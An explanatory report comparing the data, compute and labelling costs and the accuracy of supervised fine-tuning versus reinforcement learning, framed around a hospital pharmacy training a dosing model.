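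Thinking Machines trained this model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers to each. At one bit per answer, the run could provide at most 320,000 bits, and earlier research suggests that a network can store about two bits per weight. Even the smallest adapter should therefore have had ample capacity. Rank-1 LoRA did reach the same accuracy as training every weight, within the noise of the runs. Larger runs with Qwen3-8B on harder problems gave similar results.

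Adapter size mattered more with SFT than with reinforcement learning. LoRA matched full training on small and medium datasets, but low-rank adapters learned more slowly once the data exceeded their capacity. Adding adapters only to the attention layers worked worse than adding them to the other large layers, even with the same number of trainable weights. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full training, so a pharmacy that reused its learning rate from full training could wrongly conclude that LoRA doesn't work.

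Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open-weight models, has since tested the result for RL. Its guide *LoRA Without Regret* reports that rank-1 LoRA matched full training on the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. The evidence is a single comparison of rewards during 500 steps of training, without a separate test of accuracy.

In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student report, Gernitis tested both the result and its explanation. If the number of bits determines how large an adapter must be, rewarding every token should require a higher rank than rewarding the finished answer. Gernitis trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model 54 times, with rewards for the final answer, each reasoning step, or each token. Rank 1 matched full training in all three cases, and Gernitis concludes that information content doesn't determine the rank.

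This is good support for using small adapters, but a weak test of the explanation. Each run used only 1,600 rollouts of at most 1,536 tokens, so even one bit of reward per token would provide at most about 2.5 million bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has roughly a million weights and could store about 2 million bits. The runs were probably too short to fill it. The accuracy scores also came from only 100 test questions, too few to reveal a small difference between ranks.

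LoRA reduces the computation RL needs, but by less than you might expect from the size of the adapter. It skips calculating gradients for the frozen weights, which cuts a training step from about 6N to 4N operations per token, but it doesn't reduce the computation for sampling or scoring. In the worked example, SFT therefore needs a third less computation and RL only a sixth less, so the ratio between them rises from 16 to 20. The memory LoRA saves is often worth more, because memory use determines how many GPUs the pharmacy has to rent.

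### What actual runs have used

For the 175-billion-parameter model in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation and RL took 60, about 12 times as much. A petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The RL figure includes training on some ordinary text to preserve the model's general abilities. Together, the two stages took less than 2 percent of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days that OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-3.

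Recent medical projects vary much more. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned clinical guidelines into small programs and used them to write training questions with known answers. Training a 9-billion-parameter model on the same eight consumer GPUs took about 16 hours for SFT and about 33 for GRPO.

The ratio is only two, even though GRPO used 24 rollouts per question, mainly because SFT made five passes over roughly 10,000 examples while RL made one pass over about 5,000 questions. For each question in a single pass, RL took around 20 times as long. The pharmacy could get either figure from the same run, depending on whether it compared the time for one question or for the whole project.

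Two other medical projects trained models that read images as well as text. *OpenMedReason* (2026) reports that GRPO took about 20 hours and SFT about 24 on the same two GPUs. *MIRA* (2026) reports about 113 GPU-hours for SFT and 1,200 for RL, but these figures overstate the difference in computation because the H20 chips used for RL do about half as many operations a second as the A800 chips used for SFT.

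| Project | SFT | RL | RL ÷ SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | 4.9 petaflop/s-days | 60 petaflop/s-days | 12 |
| Murphy and Saenz, simulated consultations | 0.5 hours | 6 to 8 hours | 12 to 16 |
| *MIRA*, medical images | 113 GPU-hours | 1,200 GPU-hours | 11, on different chips |
| Shen and colleagues, clinical guidelines | 128 GPU-hours | 264 GPU-hours | 2 |
| *OpenMedReason*, medical images | 48 GPU-hours | about 40 GPU-hours | 0.8 |
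| Dai and colleagues, rare diseases | under 1% of the RL computation | 887 GPU-hours | over 100 |

Most of this spread comes from how long each team chose to train. Dai and colleagues ran a short round of SFT on a limited set of patient records, then ran RL for 222 hours on four Nvidia B200 chips because accuracy kept improving. Their 887 GPU-hours don't include the separate server that generated the questions and graded the answers. The *OpenMedReason* project's SFT stage was unusually long because it used a large mixture of medical datasets. The pharmacy can't use any of these ratios to work out how much computation each method would need to reach the same accuracy, since the teams used RL to improve models that had already had SFT.

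### Prices in 2026

Published prices for RL and SFT can also cover different things. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) estimates training costs for EvoLM, a family of small research models, from a rental price of $1.50 an hour for an A100 GPU. For the 4-billion-parameter version, it puts RL at about $0.0005 per question, with eight answers of 512 tokens each, and SFT at about $0.0002 per example. The SFT figure covers having a much larger model write the example, but not training on it. At the paper's rates, one training pass over a 250-token example would cost about $0.00002, so the RL step costs around 25 times as much as the SFT step, not two and a half times as the published figures suggest. The paper also assumes that generation uses the GPU half as efficiently as training does.

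Tinker, Thinking Machines' training service, charges by the token instead of by the hour. Huynh (2026) reported in *Tinker Model Pricing* that training Qwen3-8B would cost $0.44 per million tokens from 17 July 2026, up from $0.40. At that price, one pass of SFT on 5,000 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens each would cost the pharmacy $2.20. Updating the model on eight answers of the same length to each of 5,000 questions would cost $17.60, plus the cost of sampling those answers. Huynh, who writes for a company that rents out GPUs, estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as raw computing power for small models. To avoid that markup, the pharmacy would have to manage its own hardware.

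Tinker's prices also reflect how slow generation is. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists Inkling, one of the company's own models, at $1.00 per million tokens for reading a prompt and $4.05 per million for writing an answer, although both take about 2N operations per token.

If the pharmacy needs a judge model, marking the answers could cost more than training on them. Suppose the judge reads 1,500 tokens for each of the 40,000 answers, including the question and the rubric, and writes 100. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-5.6 Terra at $2 per million tokens read and $12 per million written, so marking every answer once would cost $168, almost ten times as much as the updates. With a smaller judge, at the rates of $0.05 and $0.30 that Dai and colleagues assume for their 27-billion-parameter model, the same marking would cost about $4. Either amount is less than a pharmacist would charge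 to write 5,000 demonstrations.

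## How much data does each method need, and when do labels cost more than computation?

Writing 5,000 demonstrations at 15 minutes each would take a pharmacist 1,250 hours, or about eight months of full-time work. Few hospitals could spare a pharmacist for that long, so the pharmacy needs to know how little data is enough and which kind makes the best use of its experts' time.

### What one unit of data costs

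Each SFT example is a question with a complete expert answer. Each preference training example is a question, two model answers and an expert's choice between them. RL with a verifier needs a question and a known result, such as the correct dose, while RL with a judge model usually needs a question and a rubric or reference answer.

How much experts have to write for RL depends on what the reward checks. In OpenAI's security-policy example, each row of RL data contains a question, the correct verdict and a one-sentence reference explanation. If the pharmacy wants a judge to check the reasons as well as the dose, its experts may write almost as much as for a short demonstration.

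Judging an answer usually takes less time than writing one. Physicians earned 20 taka (about 16 US cents) for each reference answer they wrote and 5 taka for each answer they rated for *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla and English. The paper's hourly rates imply that writing an answer took two or three minutes and rating one took about a minute. A dosing answer with a worked calculation would take longer to write, so the difference could be larger for the pharmacy.

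Careful judgements can still be expensive. Geng and colleagues paid licensed physicians $4 for each item they judged. The medical experts in *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) earned $22 to $35 an hour and spent about 20 minutes on each medical claim, so each claim cost about $7 to $12. Disagreement can raise the cost because a project may need several opinions on each item. In *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians were unanimous on only 55.2 percent of comparisons and split two to one on the rest. That project's preference and rubric work took 632 hours at $24 an hour, which cost about $15,200.

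A rubric written from scratch can cost more than a comparison. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians spent 17.7 minutes on each accepted rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. A model wrote rubrics for about two cents each, and using them did not reduce agreement about which AI systems were better. Those rubrics were for testing systems, but Gunjal and colleagues found that model-written rubrics also worked about as well as physicians' for training, provided the model writing them had a reference answer.

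Prices also vary with the difficulty of the case and the country. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, needed 8 to 16 physician-hours to write each clinical case and another 2 to 4 to review it. In Chinese law, *PLawBench* (2026) reports about three hours and more than 100 yuan (about $14) per question, and *LexPilot* (2026) paid legal experts $15 an hour. The pharmacy should time its own staff on a few dozen examples before budgeting, because a published price may be off by a factor of ten for its work.

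### How to divide a labelling budget

Raghavendra and colleagues used over 1,000 training runs to study how to divide labels between demonstrations for SFT and comparisons for DPO. They tested summarising, helpfulness, following instructions and school mathematics, with 100 to 20,000 examples. SFT alone did best below about 1,000 examples. Comparisons became more useful as the number of examples grew, and three comparisons to each demonstration often worked well. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples in that ratio did as well as 20,000 with the ratio reversed.

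Some SFT was still necessary, but 1,000 of the 10,000 mathematics examples were enough to overcome the cold-start problem. If the pharmacy can afford only a few hundred items, these results suggest that its experts should write demonstrations. If it can afford 10,000, they should write perhaps 1,000 to 2,500 demonstrations and spend the rest of their time comparing answers.

Those results are for demonstrations and comparisons that cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues also simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Spending a large share of the budget on SFT made sense only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons, which is unlikely if experts write the demonstrations. But in mathematics, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

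The split of an annotation budget between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often does not have to be precise. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, call a split near-optimal if its score is within a chosen percentage of the best score. With a tolerance of 10 percent, near-optimal splits covered 55 to 75 percent of the possible range on most tasks for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The near-optimal range was usually narrower for smaller models.

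They recommend testing five splits on a small model and using the middle of its near-optimal range for the large one. On the large model, this split met a 5 percent tolerance in 94.3 percent of cases and a 10 percent tolerance in 97.1 percent. The small-model test may not be needed, though, because any continuous range that covers more than half of the possible splits includes an even one. A team that divided its budget equally might often do as well.

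A 10 percent tolerance is also too loose for drug doses. If the model trained with the best split gives the right dose 90 percent of the time, a model that is right 81 percent of the time falls within the tolerance, even though it gives almost twice as many wrong doses. The pharmacy would want a much smaller tolerance, and then the choice of split matters more.

The study differs from the pharmacy's project in other ways. Its main analysis leaves out budgets below 5,000 examples because the results were too noisy, and a hospital pharmacy would probably have fewer than that. It covers general tasks, models of at most 14 billion parameters, and test questions similar to the training data. Most runs used DPO, but a set of GRPO runs with Llama models showed the same pattern with somewhat larger fluctuations.

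Both studies count only the cost of labels because training cost so little. Wang, Verma and colleagues estimate that computation costs $0.00002 to $0.0003 per example, while a human label costs $0.50 to $1.00. Raghavendra and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples in about an hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75 an hour, which works out to $0.000175 per example. Their paper gives $0.00001, which doesn't match its other figures. Even at the highest of these estimates, a 50-cent label costs over 1,600 times as much as training on it. A model-generated label that costs a tenth of a cent is only about three times as expensive as the training.

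### When computation catches up

The estimates above are for SFT and DPO. With GRPO, the pharmacy must also pay to generate answers, and perhaps to run a judge model on them.

Suppose the pharmacy trains an 8-billion-parameter model at Tinker's price of $0.44 per million tokens and pays the same price to generate tokens. GRPO samples eight answers per question. A paid judge reads each answer plus 500 other tokens at $2 per million tokens, then writes 100 tokens at $12 per million. A project might make five passes over the data in each of five runs, four of which fail, so the last column shows the cost of 25 passes.

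| Training method | Computation per question, one pass | 25 passes |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 1,000-token demonstration | $0.0004 | $0.01 |
| GRPO, 1,000-token answers, verifier | $0.007 | $0.18 |
| GRPO, 1,000-token answers, paid judge | $0.04 | $1.02 |
| GRPO, 8,000-token answers, verifier | $0.06 | $1.41 |
| GRPO, 8,000-token answers, paid judge | $0.20 | $5.05 |

With short answers and a verifier, a 50-cent label costs more than all the computation. With long reasoning and a paid judge, the computation costs five to ten times as much as a label priced between 50 cents and a dollar. Showing the judge only a 1,000-token final answer, without the reasoning, would reduce the $5.05 to about $2.25. But if a pharmacist earning $100 an hour spends six minutes on each question, each label costs $10, more than the computation in any row.

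Commercial services can be far more expensive. Jesson's *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?* reports bills from OpenAI's service, which charged $100 per hour of training. For extracting names from text, RL on ten examples cost $65.07, including $15.07 for the judge model, while SFT on the same ten cost $0.09. RL therefore cost $6.51 per example, more than Geng and colleagues paid a physician to judge one.

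Larger jobs cost less per example, but the total can still be high. For a customer-service dataset with 3,866 examples, Jesson estimates the cost of RL at $10,591, including $4,218 for the judge. The SFT and RL runs used different OpenAI models, so their costs are better evidence about prices than about which method works better.

### Can RL work with a handful of prompts?

The price of each label would hardly matter if RL needed only a few questions. When OpenAI announced its RL service in December 2024, it promised expert models from "very little training data", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI's new AI Reinforcement Fine-Tuning could transform how scientists use its models*.

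In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model in separate runs, each on a single problem, such as one about wind pressure on a sail. The best problem raised the model's score on the MATH500 test from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, the same score as training on 1,209 problems produced.

The sail problem probably taught the model very little mathematics. The model could already do most of it, and the reference answer was slightly wrong (12.8 instead of 12.7). Part of the improvement came from fixing the format of the model's answers. Training that only encouraged more varied output, with no reward for correct answers, raised the score by 27.4 points. Wang, Yang and colleagues ranked the problems by first training on all 1,209, although most of the other problems they tried worked nearly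 as well.

Training on one problem reduced the number of labels needed but not the amount of computation. Each training step sampled 1,024 answers, so 1,400 steps required about 1.4 million answers. For the pharmacy's larger model, generating and training on that many 1,000-token answers would cost about $1,260 at the prices above.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested random sets of 8 to 2,048 problems. Eight were enough for Qwen models on mathematics and science, and adding more made little difference. Llama models needed at least 512, as did a Qwen model on graph puzzles, which are rare in pre-training text. With only eight problems, Llama quickly earned perfect rewards, but its reasoning often didn't support its answers. This suggests that it was memorising them.

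Llama did learn from eight problems after SFT on 43,500 worked solutions, and it learned more if continued pre-training on 52 billion tokens of mathematics came first. So the small RL dataset worked because of extensive earlier training. The eight problems came from a larger pool that the researchers had filtered by sampling 16 answers to each problem and keeping the problems with both correct and incorrect answers. This filtering requires the correct answer to every problem in the pool.

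They found that, in most settings, giving up to 30 percent of the training problems a wrong reference answer did little harm. Paying a second pharmacist to check every training label may therefore be poor value, although the test questions still need checking.

In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100, 200 or 500 puzzles. Accuracy rose in 16 of 18 runs. On spatial puzzles it rose from 26.1 percent to between 49.9 and 56.7 percent, and on graph puzzles it rose from 29.4 to at most 36.5 percent. On counting problems, 100 examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy from 31.3 to 44.2 percent, but 100 easy examples lowered it to 21.9 percent.

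Each run took 5 to 12 hours on four A100 GPUs, or $30 to $72 at a rental price of $1.50 per GPU-hour. Bauer and colleagues ran each version only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. *Beyond Variance* (2026) also warns that RL with very few prompts can be highly sensitive to which answers the model samples.

A small dataset figure can also count only part of the training data. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) uses as few as 128 demonstrations but combines them with a separate set of problems with known answers. In Jesson's tests, RL on two conversations improved a model's command-line work, while RL on two customer-service conversations made the model worse at customer service.

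A few hundred questions might therefore be enough for the pharmacy if the model already gets many doses right and only needs to become more reliable. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends testing whether it does before training. A few hundred questions are much less likely to be enough to teach the model rules that appear only in the hospital's handbook.

### A full bill

Suppose 1,000 demonstrations for SFT and 1,000 questions for RL would produce equally good models. A pharmacist takes 15 minutes to write a demonstration, but six minutes to prepare an RL question by writing a short reference answer and correcting a rubric that a model has drafted. The RL project also starts with SFT on 100 demonstrations.

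For RL, the pharmacists spend 20 hours testing the reward and reading high-scoring answers, and an engineer spends 60 hours building the verifier and the judge. Either method needs another 20 hours of engineering. To evaluate the result, pharmacists write and mark 300 new test questions, at eight minutes each. The pharmacists and the engineer each cost $100 an hour. The training costs come from the table above and assume 1,000-token answers, a paid judge, five passes of RL and three of SFT.

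| Item | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | $25,000 | $2,500 |
| RL questions and rubrics | – | $10,000 |
| Building and testing the reward | – | $8,000 |
| Other engineering | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Computation for the successful run | $1 | $203 |
| Four failed runs | $5 | $813 |
| Evaluation | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total | $31,007 | $27,516 |

RL is cheaper here because it needs 185 hours of pharmacists' time instead of 290. Computation makes up less than 4 percent of its bill. If the engineer's rate stays at $100 and only the pharmacists' rate changes, the totals are

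SFT = $2,007 + 290 × hourly rate

RL = $9,016 + 185 × hourly rate

The two bills are equal at about $67 an hour. If the model writes 8,000 tokens per answer and the judge reads them all, RL costs another $4,032 and the break-even rate rises to about $105 an hour.

| Pharmacist's hourly rate | SFT | RL, 1,000-token answers | RL, 8,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | $8,967 | $13,456 | $17,488 |
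| $60 | $19,407 | $20,116 | $24,148 |
| $100 | $31,007 | $27,516 | $31,548 |
| $150 | $45,507 | $36,766 | $40,798 |

Failed runs add more to the cost of RL than to that of SFT. With 20 failures instead of four for each method, SFT would cost $21 more and RL about $3,250 more, so the two methods would cost the same for short answers if labelling cost about $98 an hour. If RL needed only 200 questions but the same number of rollouts, the costs would be equal at about $38 an hour.

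The time it takes to write a demonstration matters most. If a model drafts the answers and the pharmacists can correct each one in five minutes, SFT needs about 123 hours of their time and RL about 168, so SFT is cheaper at any hourly rate.

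## Does reinforcement learning give better domain answers than supervised fine-tuning?

The cost estimates for the pharmacy's project assumed that SFT and RL would produce equally good models. In experiments they usually don't, and the better method varies by study. SFT did much better at diagnosing GPU faults, RL did better on counting problems and legal translation, and a mixture of the two did best in medicine. The SFT data also varies, with some studies using perfect answers, others a stronger model's answers, and others the model's own answers after a check.

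### Perfect demonstrations

Sagtani and Garg measured how much RL adds once a model has learned from good demonstrations. They used their GPU-fault benchmark, after removing a leak that revealed the answers. In each task, the model reads a faulty training configuration and log excerpts, names the fault, calculates quantities such as the true batch size, and corrects the settings. A program checks each part and gives partial credit, so scores range from 0 to 1.

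Sagtani and Garg trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 1,200 tasks. The program that generated the tasks also supplied the correct answers, which served as demonstrations. In a short pilot, one pass of SFT raised the score from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of GRPO left it almost unchanged at 0.314. They then rewrote their plan before the main experiment, making the main question whether GRPO improves a model that has already had SFT.

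| Training | 200 hard tasks | 241 tasks in unfamiliar forms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| SFT | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |
| GRPO alone | 0.325 | 0.370 |

On the hard tasks, adding GRPO after SFT gained 0.22 percentage points, about 1 percent of the 17.2 points still available. The 95 percent interval was −0.06 to 0.51, so the true gain could be zero. On the unfamiliar forms, GRPO gained 0.33 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.68.

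The kind of mistakes that remained may explain this. Suppose a task has three parts and, after SFT, the model always gets only the third one wrong. All eight answers in a group score 0.67, so every advantage is zero and GRPO has nothing to reinforce, although a third of the marks are still available. If the model got the third part right half the time, four answers would score 1 and four would score 0.67, and training would reinforce the complete ones. Sagtani and Garg looked at 160 hard tasks on which the SFT model still lost marks. On 95 of them, it got the same score in all three attempts.

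They offer this as a hypothesis, and three attempts are too few to settle it. A model that avoids a mistake one time in five will still make it three times in a row about half the time. At that rate, a group of eight answers would include at least one without the mistake 83 percent of the time, which is often enough for GRPO to learn from. Longer training might therefore have fixed some of the repeated mistakes.

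The training was short, with the model generating 7,680 answers in 60 steps. In the medical experiments by Chen and colleagues, the model generated 1,024 answers per step, so it passed that total within eight steps. One of their reward curves, for exam questions, rose only from 0.29 to 0.38 in the first 20 steps. GRPO alone might have done much better on the GPU faults with a longer run or a higher learning rate, though it was about 50 points behind.

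The result also comes from one training run per method on a single model with 3 billion parameters. The demonstrations contained no errors, whereas a pharmacist's would contain some. Still, the whole study cost $8.69 in computation, so a team with its own verifier could repeat it before paying for a large RL run.

### The model's own correct answers

Outside demonstrations give SFT information that RL never receives. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) removed this advantage by comparing GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, so both methods learned only from the model's own answers and the same verifier. The problems come from a slightly stricter version of the generator that Bauer and colleagues used for their counting problems. One problem starts with the whole numbers from 7 to 32, keeps those divisible by 7, multiplies them by 3 and continues through further steps. The answer is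 always a single integer.

Chaudhry compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning with GRPO by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on three sets of questions, with three runs for each method on each set. On the easy and mixed sets, each method had 19,200 sampled answers to learn from. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning had the advantage of a search over 27 training configurations, while GRPO used one recipe throughout.

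| Training questions | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| 73 that the model sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

The untrained model scored 67.3 percent, so rejection-sampling fine-tuning barely changed its accuracy. The software always chose the most probable next token, so these scores are for the model's most probable answer, or close to it.

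Easy questions dominated the fine-tuning data, as you'd expect when rejection sampling keeps every correct answer. In the mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 answers it kept were to hard questions. On the 100 hardest test problems, GRPO scored between 41 and 58 percent, rejection-sampling fine-tuning between 23 and 30 percent, and the untrained model 29 percent. Limiting the number of answers kept per question might narrow the gap, but Chaudhry did not test this.

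Another possible reason for GRPO's lead is that it samples new answers as the model improves. To test this, Chaudhry ran three rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the 73 questions, sampling each time from the latest version of the model. Accuracy rose from 66.9 to 70.1 percent, closing about 30 percent of the 10.9-point gap. This estimate is uncertain because running the same model on another machine changed its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The rest of the gap could come from learning from wrong answers, from sampling new answers at all 300 steps instead of three times, or from GRPO's higher learning rate and larger number of samples on this set.

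Chaudhry cites work by Xiong and colleagues and by Samineni and colleagues that found a much smaller gap, with fine-tuning on filtered answers coming close to GRPO. Their methods sampled new answers at every iteration, and Xiong and colleagues used about 860,000 problems instead of 100. So the experiment is mainly evidence against training repeatedly on one old batch of answers to a few questions. It also provides no evidence about SFT on an expert's answers.

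Chaudhry used two control runs to test whether GRPO needs a correct reward. Accuracy fell to 47.7 percent when rewards were random, and to 63.7 percent when any clearly stated final answer earned a reward, right or wrong. In the one-problem experiments by Wang, Yang and colleagues, by contrast, training with no reward for correct answers still raised the score considerably.

Learning the format mattered more when the software drew tokens at random, as chatbots usually do. The untrained model was right on 42.5 percent of attempts, compared with 60.3 percent after training with the format-only reward and between 70 and 77 percent with the correctness reward. At least half of GRPO's gain here could therefore come from learning to finish and state an answer. The exact share is uncertain because each control was run only once.

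Chaudhry also gave each model 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems. The untrained model solved 98 percent of them at least once, and the GRPO models solved about 96 percent. RL made the model much more likely to be right on a given attempt, but did not increase the number of problems it could solve within 64 attempts.

### A teacher's answers inside RL

SFT followed by RL trains a model first on a teacher's answers and then on its own. Chen and colleagues combined the two in a single stage, called one-stage policy optimisation (OnePO), and used it to train the HuatuoGPT-3 medical models.

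For each question, the policy writes eight answers and OnePO adds one that a teacher model wrote in advance. If the teacher's answer gets a higher reward than the best of the eight, it replaces one of them at random before the GRPO update. Otherwise OnePO leaves it out, which Chen and colleagues call teacher retirement. As the policy improves, fewer of the teacher's answers beat its best, and training becomes ordinary GRPO.

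OnePO also counters gradient starvation, the weak gradient on unlikely tokens in a teacher's answer. When the answer has a positive advantage, OnePO scales up the gradient to roughly its strength in SFT, but only on tokens with a probability below 0.1. For a token with a probability of 0.001, this makes the gradient about 1,000 times stronger.

A pilot tested OnePO on a single question, "What is the most powerful medicine of 2026?" The teacher's answer named AHA-Medicine, which Chen and colleagues had made up. A judge model gave a reward of 0.5 for repeating the claim and 1.0 for recognising that the medicine was fictitious. Pure RL never produced the name, and the usual mixture of teacher answers and rollouts earned a reward near zero throughout. SFT followed by RL levelled off at 0.5, while OnePO reached 1.0. Over the first eight steps, OnePO raised the typical probability of the tokens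 in the name from about 0.1 percent to 99 percent. Without the stronger gradient, the probability stayed near 0.1 percent.

The pilot is good evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar phrase this way. It is weaker evidence about medical knowledge, because it involved only one question and the highest reward went to a model that rejected what the teacher had told it. The pharmacy would want its model to accept a dose given in its handbook.

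In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues used each method to train Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 20,000 medical questions. The model had not previously been trained as an assistant with SFT or RL. The teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model.

| Training | HealthBench | Medbullets | MMLU-Pro, medical | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 30.7 | 41.2 | 11.7 |
| SFT | 36.8 | 56.6 | 71.0 | 17.2 |
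| RL alone | 59.8 | 48.1 | 75.0 | 20.0 |
| SFT, then RL | 64.5 | 63.5 | 80.0 | 22.5 |
| OnePO | 67.2 | 65.2 | 82.0 | 25.9 |

On HealthBench, which grades open-ended answers, OnePO scored 2.7 points above SFT followed by RL and 7.4 above RL alone. Its lead over SFT followed by RL was similar on the three multiple-choice exams. The scores have no error margins, so a difference of two or three points may not be reliable. The benefit of using a teacher at all is clearer, particularly on Medbullets, where even SFT alone beat RL alone.

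Retiring the teacher's answers during training made a large difference. With GPT-5 Chat as the teacher, OnePO scored 65.4 on HealthBench, but only 52.7 when the teacher's answers stayed in training throughout. The lower score is worse than that of RL with no teacher and close to GPT-5 Chat's own score of 51.9. A weaker teacher did little harm when its answers could be retired. Replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with the small Qwen3-8B lowered the score only from 67.2 to 66.0.

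The HealthBench scores need some caution because the training reward closely resembles the test. Half the training questions were open-ended, and each had a rubric of up to eight criteria that added or subtracted points, following HealthBench's method. The judge model used in training had learned from labels by GPT-4.1, which also grades HealthBench. When Chen and colleagues trained only on exam questions, the model scored 24.2 on HealthBench, barely above the untrained model. It scored 63.7 when trained only on questions with rubrics, but its Medbullets score fell to 44.8.

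There is still evidence that the improvement is real. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, and OnePO's gain remained about as large when GPT-5 Chat graded the answers instead. But SFT didn't use the rubrics, while RL trained the model against thousands of them, so HealthBench favours RL in this comparison. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learned the teacher's style from SFT but not how to satisfy new criteria. On HealthBench Professional, a related test that adjusts for answer length, OnePO's lead over SFT followed by RL was only 1.3 points.

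A larger version trained on more data shows the same contrast between kinds of test. HuatuoGPT-3-27B scored 71.4 on HealthBench Professional to 62.5 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but 48.1 on the MedXpertQA exam to GPT-6 Astra's 64.4. A pharmacy could likewise end up with a small model that scores higher than a leading commercial model on the pharmacy's own rubric but answers fewer pharmacology exam questions correctly.

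### Physics and translation

SFT did slightly better than reinforcement learning on physics problems, but only with the right teacher model. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on synthetic problems. The model had to write each answer as a short program, and a verifier compared the program's outputs with those of a reference solution. For SFT, three larger models wrote solutions, and the training data included only the solutions that reached the right answer.

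The untrained model solved 39.4 percent of new synthetic problems on a single attempt. RL raised this to 54.1 percent, and SFT on solutions by a teacher model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, raised it to 58.4 percent. SFT did worse than RL with the other two teachers, reaching 50.4 percent with solutions by gpt-oss-120B and 47.3 percent with solutions by Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the weakest of the three teachers at solving the problems, but Woodward and colleagues think its reasoning was closest in style and complexity to what the small model could already do.

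On problems from textbooks and lecture notes, RL scored 14.4 percent and SFT 10.1 percent. Both methods mainly reduced factual errors, according to a model's classification of the mistakes. On ten problems where both had helped a lot, major factual errors per wrong answer fell from 0.55 to 0.28 after RL and to 0.32 after SFT. The RL result fits the results of Yang, Zang and colleagues on factual recall, although the factual-error category also included misreading the question.

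In legal translation, RL scored higher than SFT on the automatic measures in every comparison. *Reasoning Before Translation* (An, Jungo and colleagues, 2026) trained three models on just under 20,000 sentence pairs from Swiss law. Its RL runs used GRPO with one reward for the expected layout and another for ChrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with the reference. RL raised a 9-billion-parameter model's ChrF score from 51.8 to 56.0, while SFT on the reference translations lowered it to 51.4, and to 49.4 when the training data included a larger model's reasoning. A 12-billion-parameter model that started out better gained much less from RL, rising from 56.7 to 57.3.

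It is hard to say whether RL produced better legal translations. A legal expert rated 240 translations, and the ratings had almost no correlation with ChrF scores (0.05). RL also came first on COMET, which is meant to capture meaning, but COMET's correlation with the expert's ratings was still only 0.24. An and colleagues don't report how the expert rated RL's translations against those of SFT, which a law firm would need to know.

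*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) compared GRPO with SFT on translation from English into 13 languages. GRPO needed no reference translations because its reward came from two models that judge a translation against the original sentence. SFT used reference translations of the same sentences, about 1,000 per language. After one pass through the data, the two methods performed about equally well. With three passes, SFT was better on average, though the differences were mostly small.

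The best method depended on the language. For Basque, GRPO raised the score by 2.9 points, compared with 2.5 for three passes of SFT. For Arabic, where the original model was already fairly good and one of the scoring models was less accurate, GRPO added 0.1 points and SFT 1.3. Both methods helped most with Traditional Chinese, where the original model did worst. GRPO is attractive even where its translations are slightly worse, because it saves the cost of translators.

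### Why the results differ

| Study and test, scored out of 100 | SFT data | Before training | SFT | RL alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagtani and Garg, GPU faults | Perfect answers | 30.9 | 82.8 | 32.5 |
| Woodward and colleagues, synthetic physics | Checked answers from a well-matched teacher | 39.4 | 58.4 | 54.1 |
| Chen and colleagues, Medbullets | Answers from a large teacher | 30.7 | 56.6 | 48.1 |
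| Chen and colleagues, HealthBench | Answers from a large teacher | 22.1 | 36.8 | 59.8 |
| An and colleagues, legal translation | Reference translations | 51.8 | 51.4 | 56.0 |
| Chaudhry, counting, mixed set | The model's own correct answers | 67.3 | 69.6 | 78.8 |

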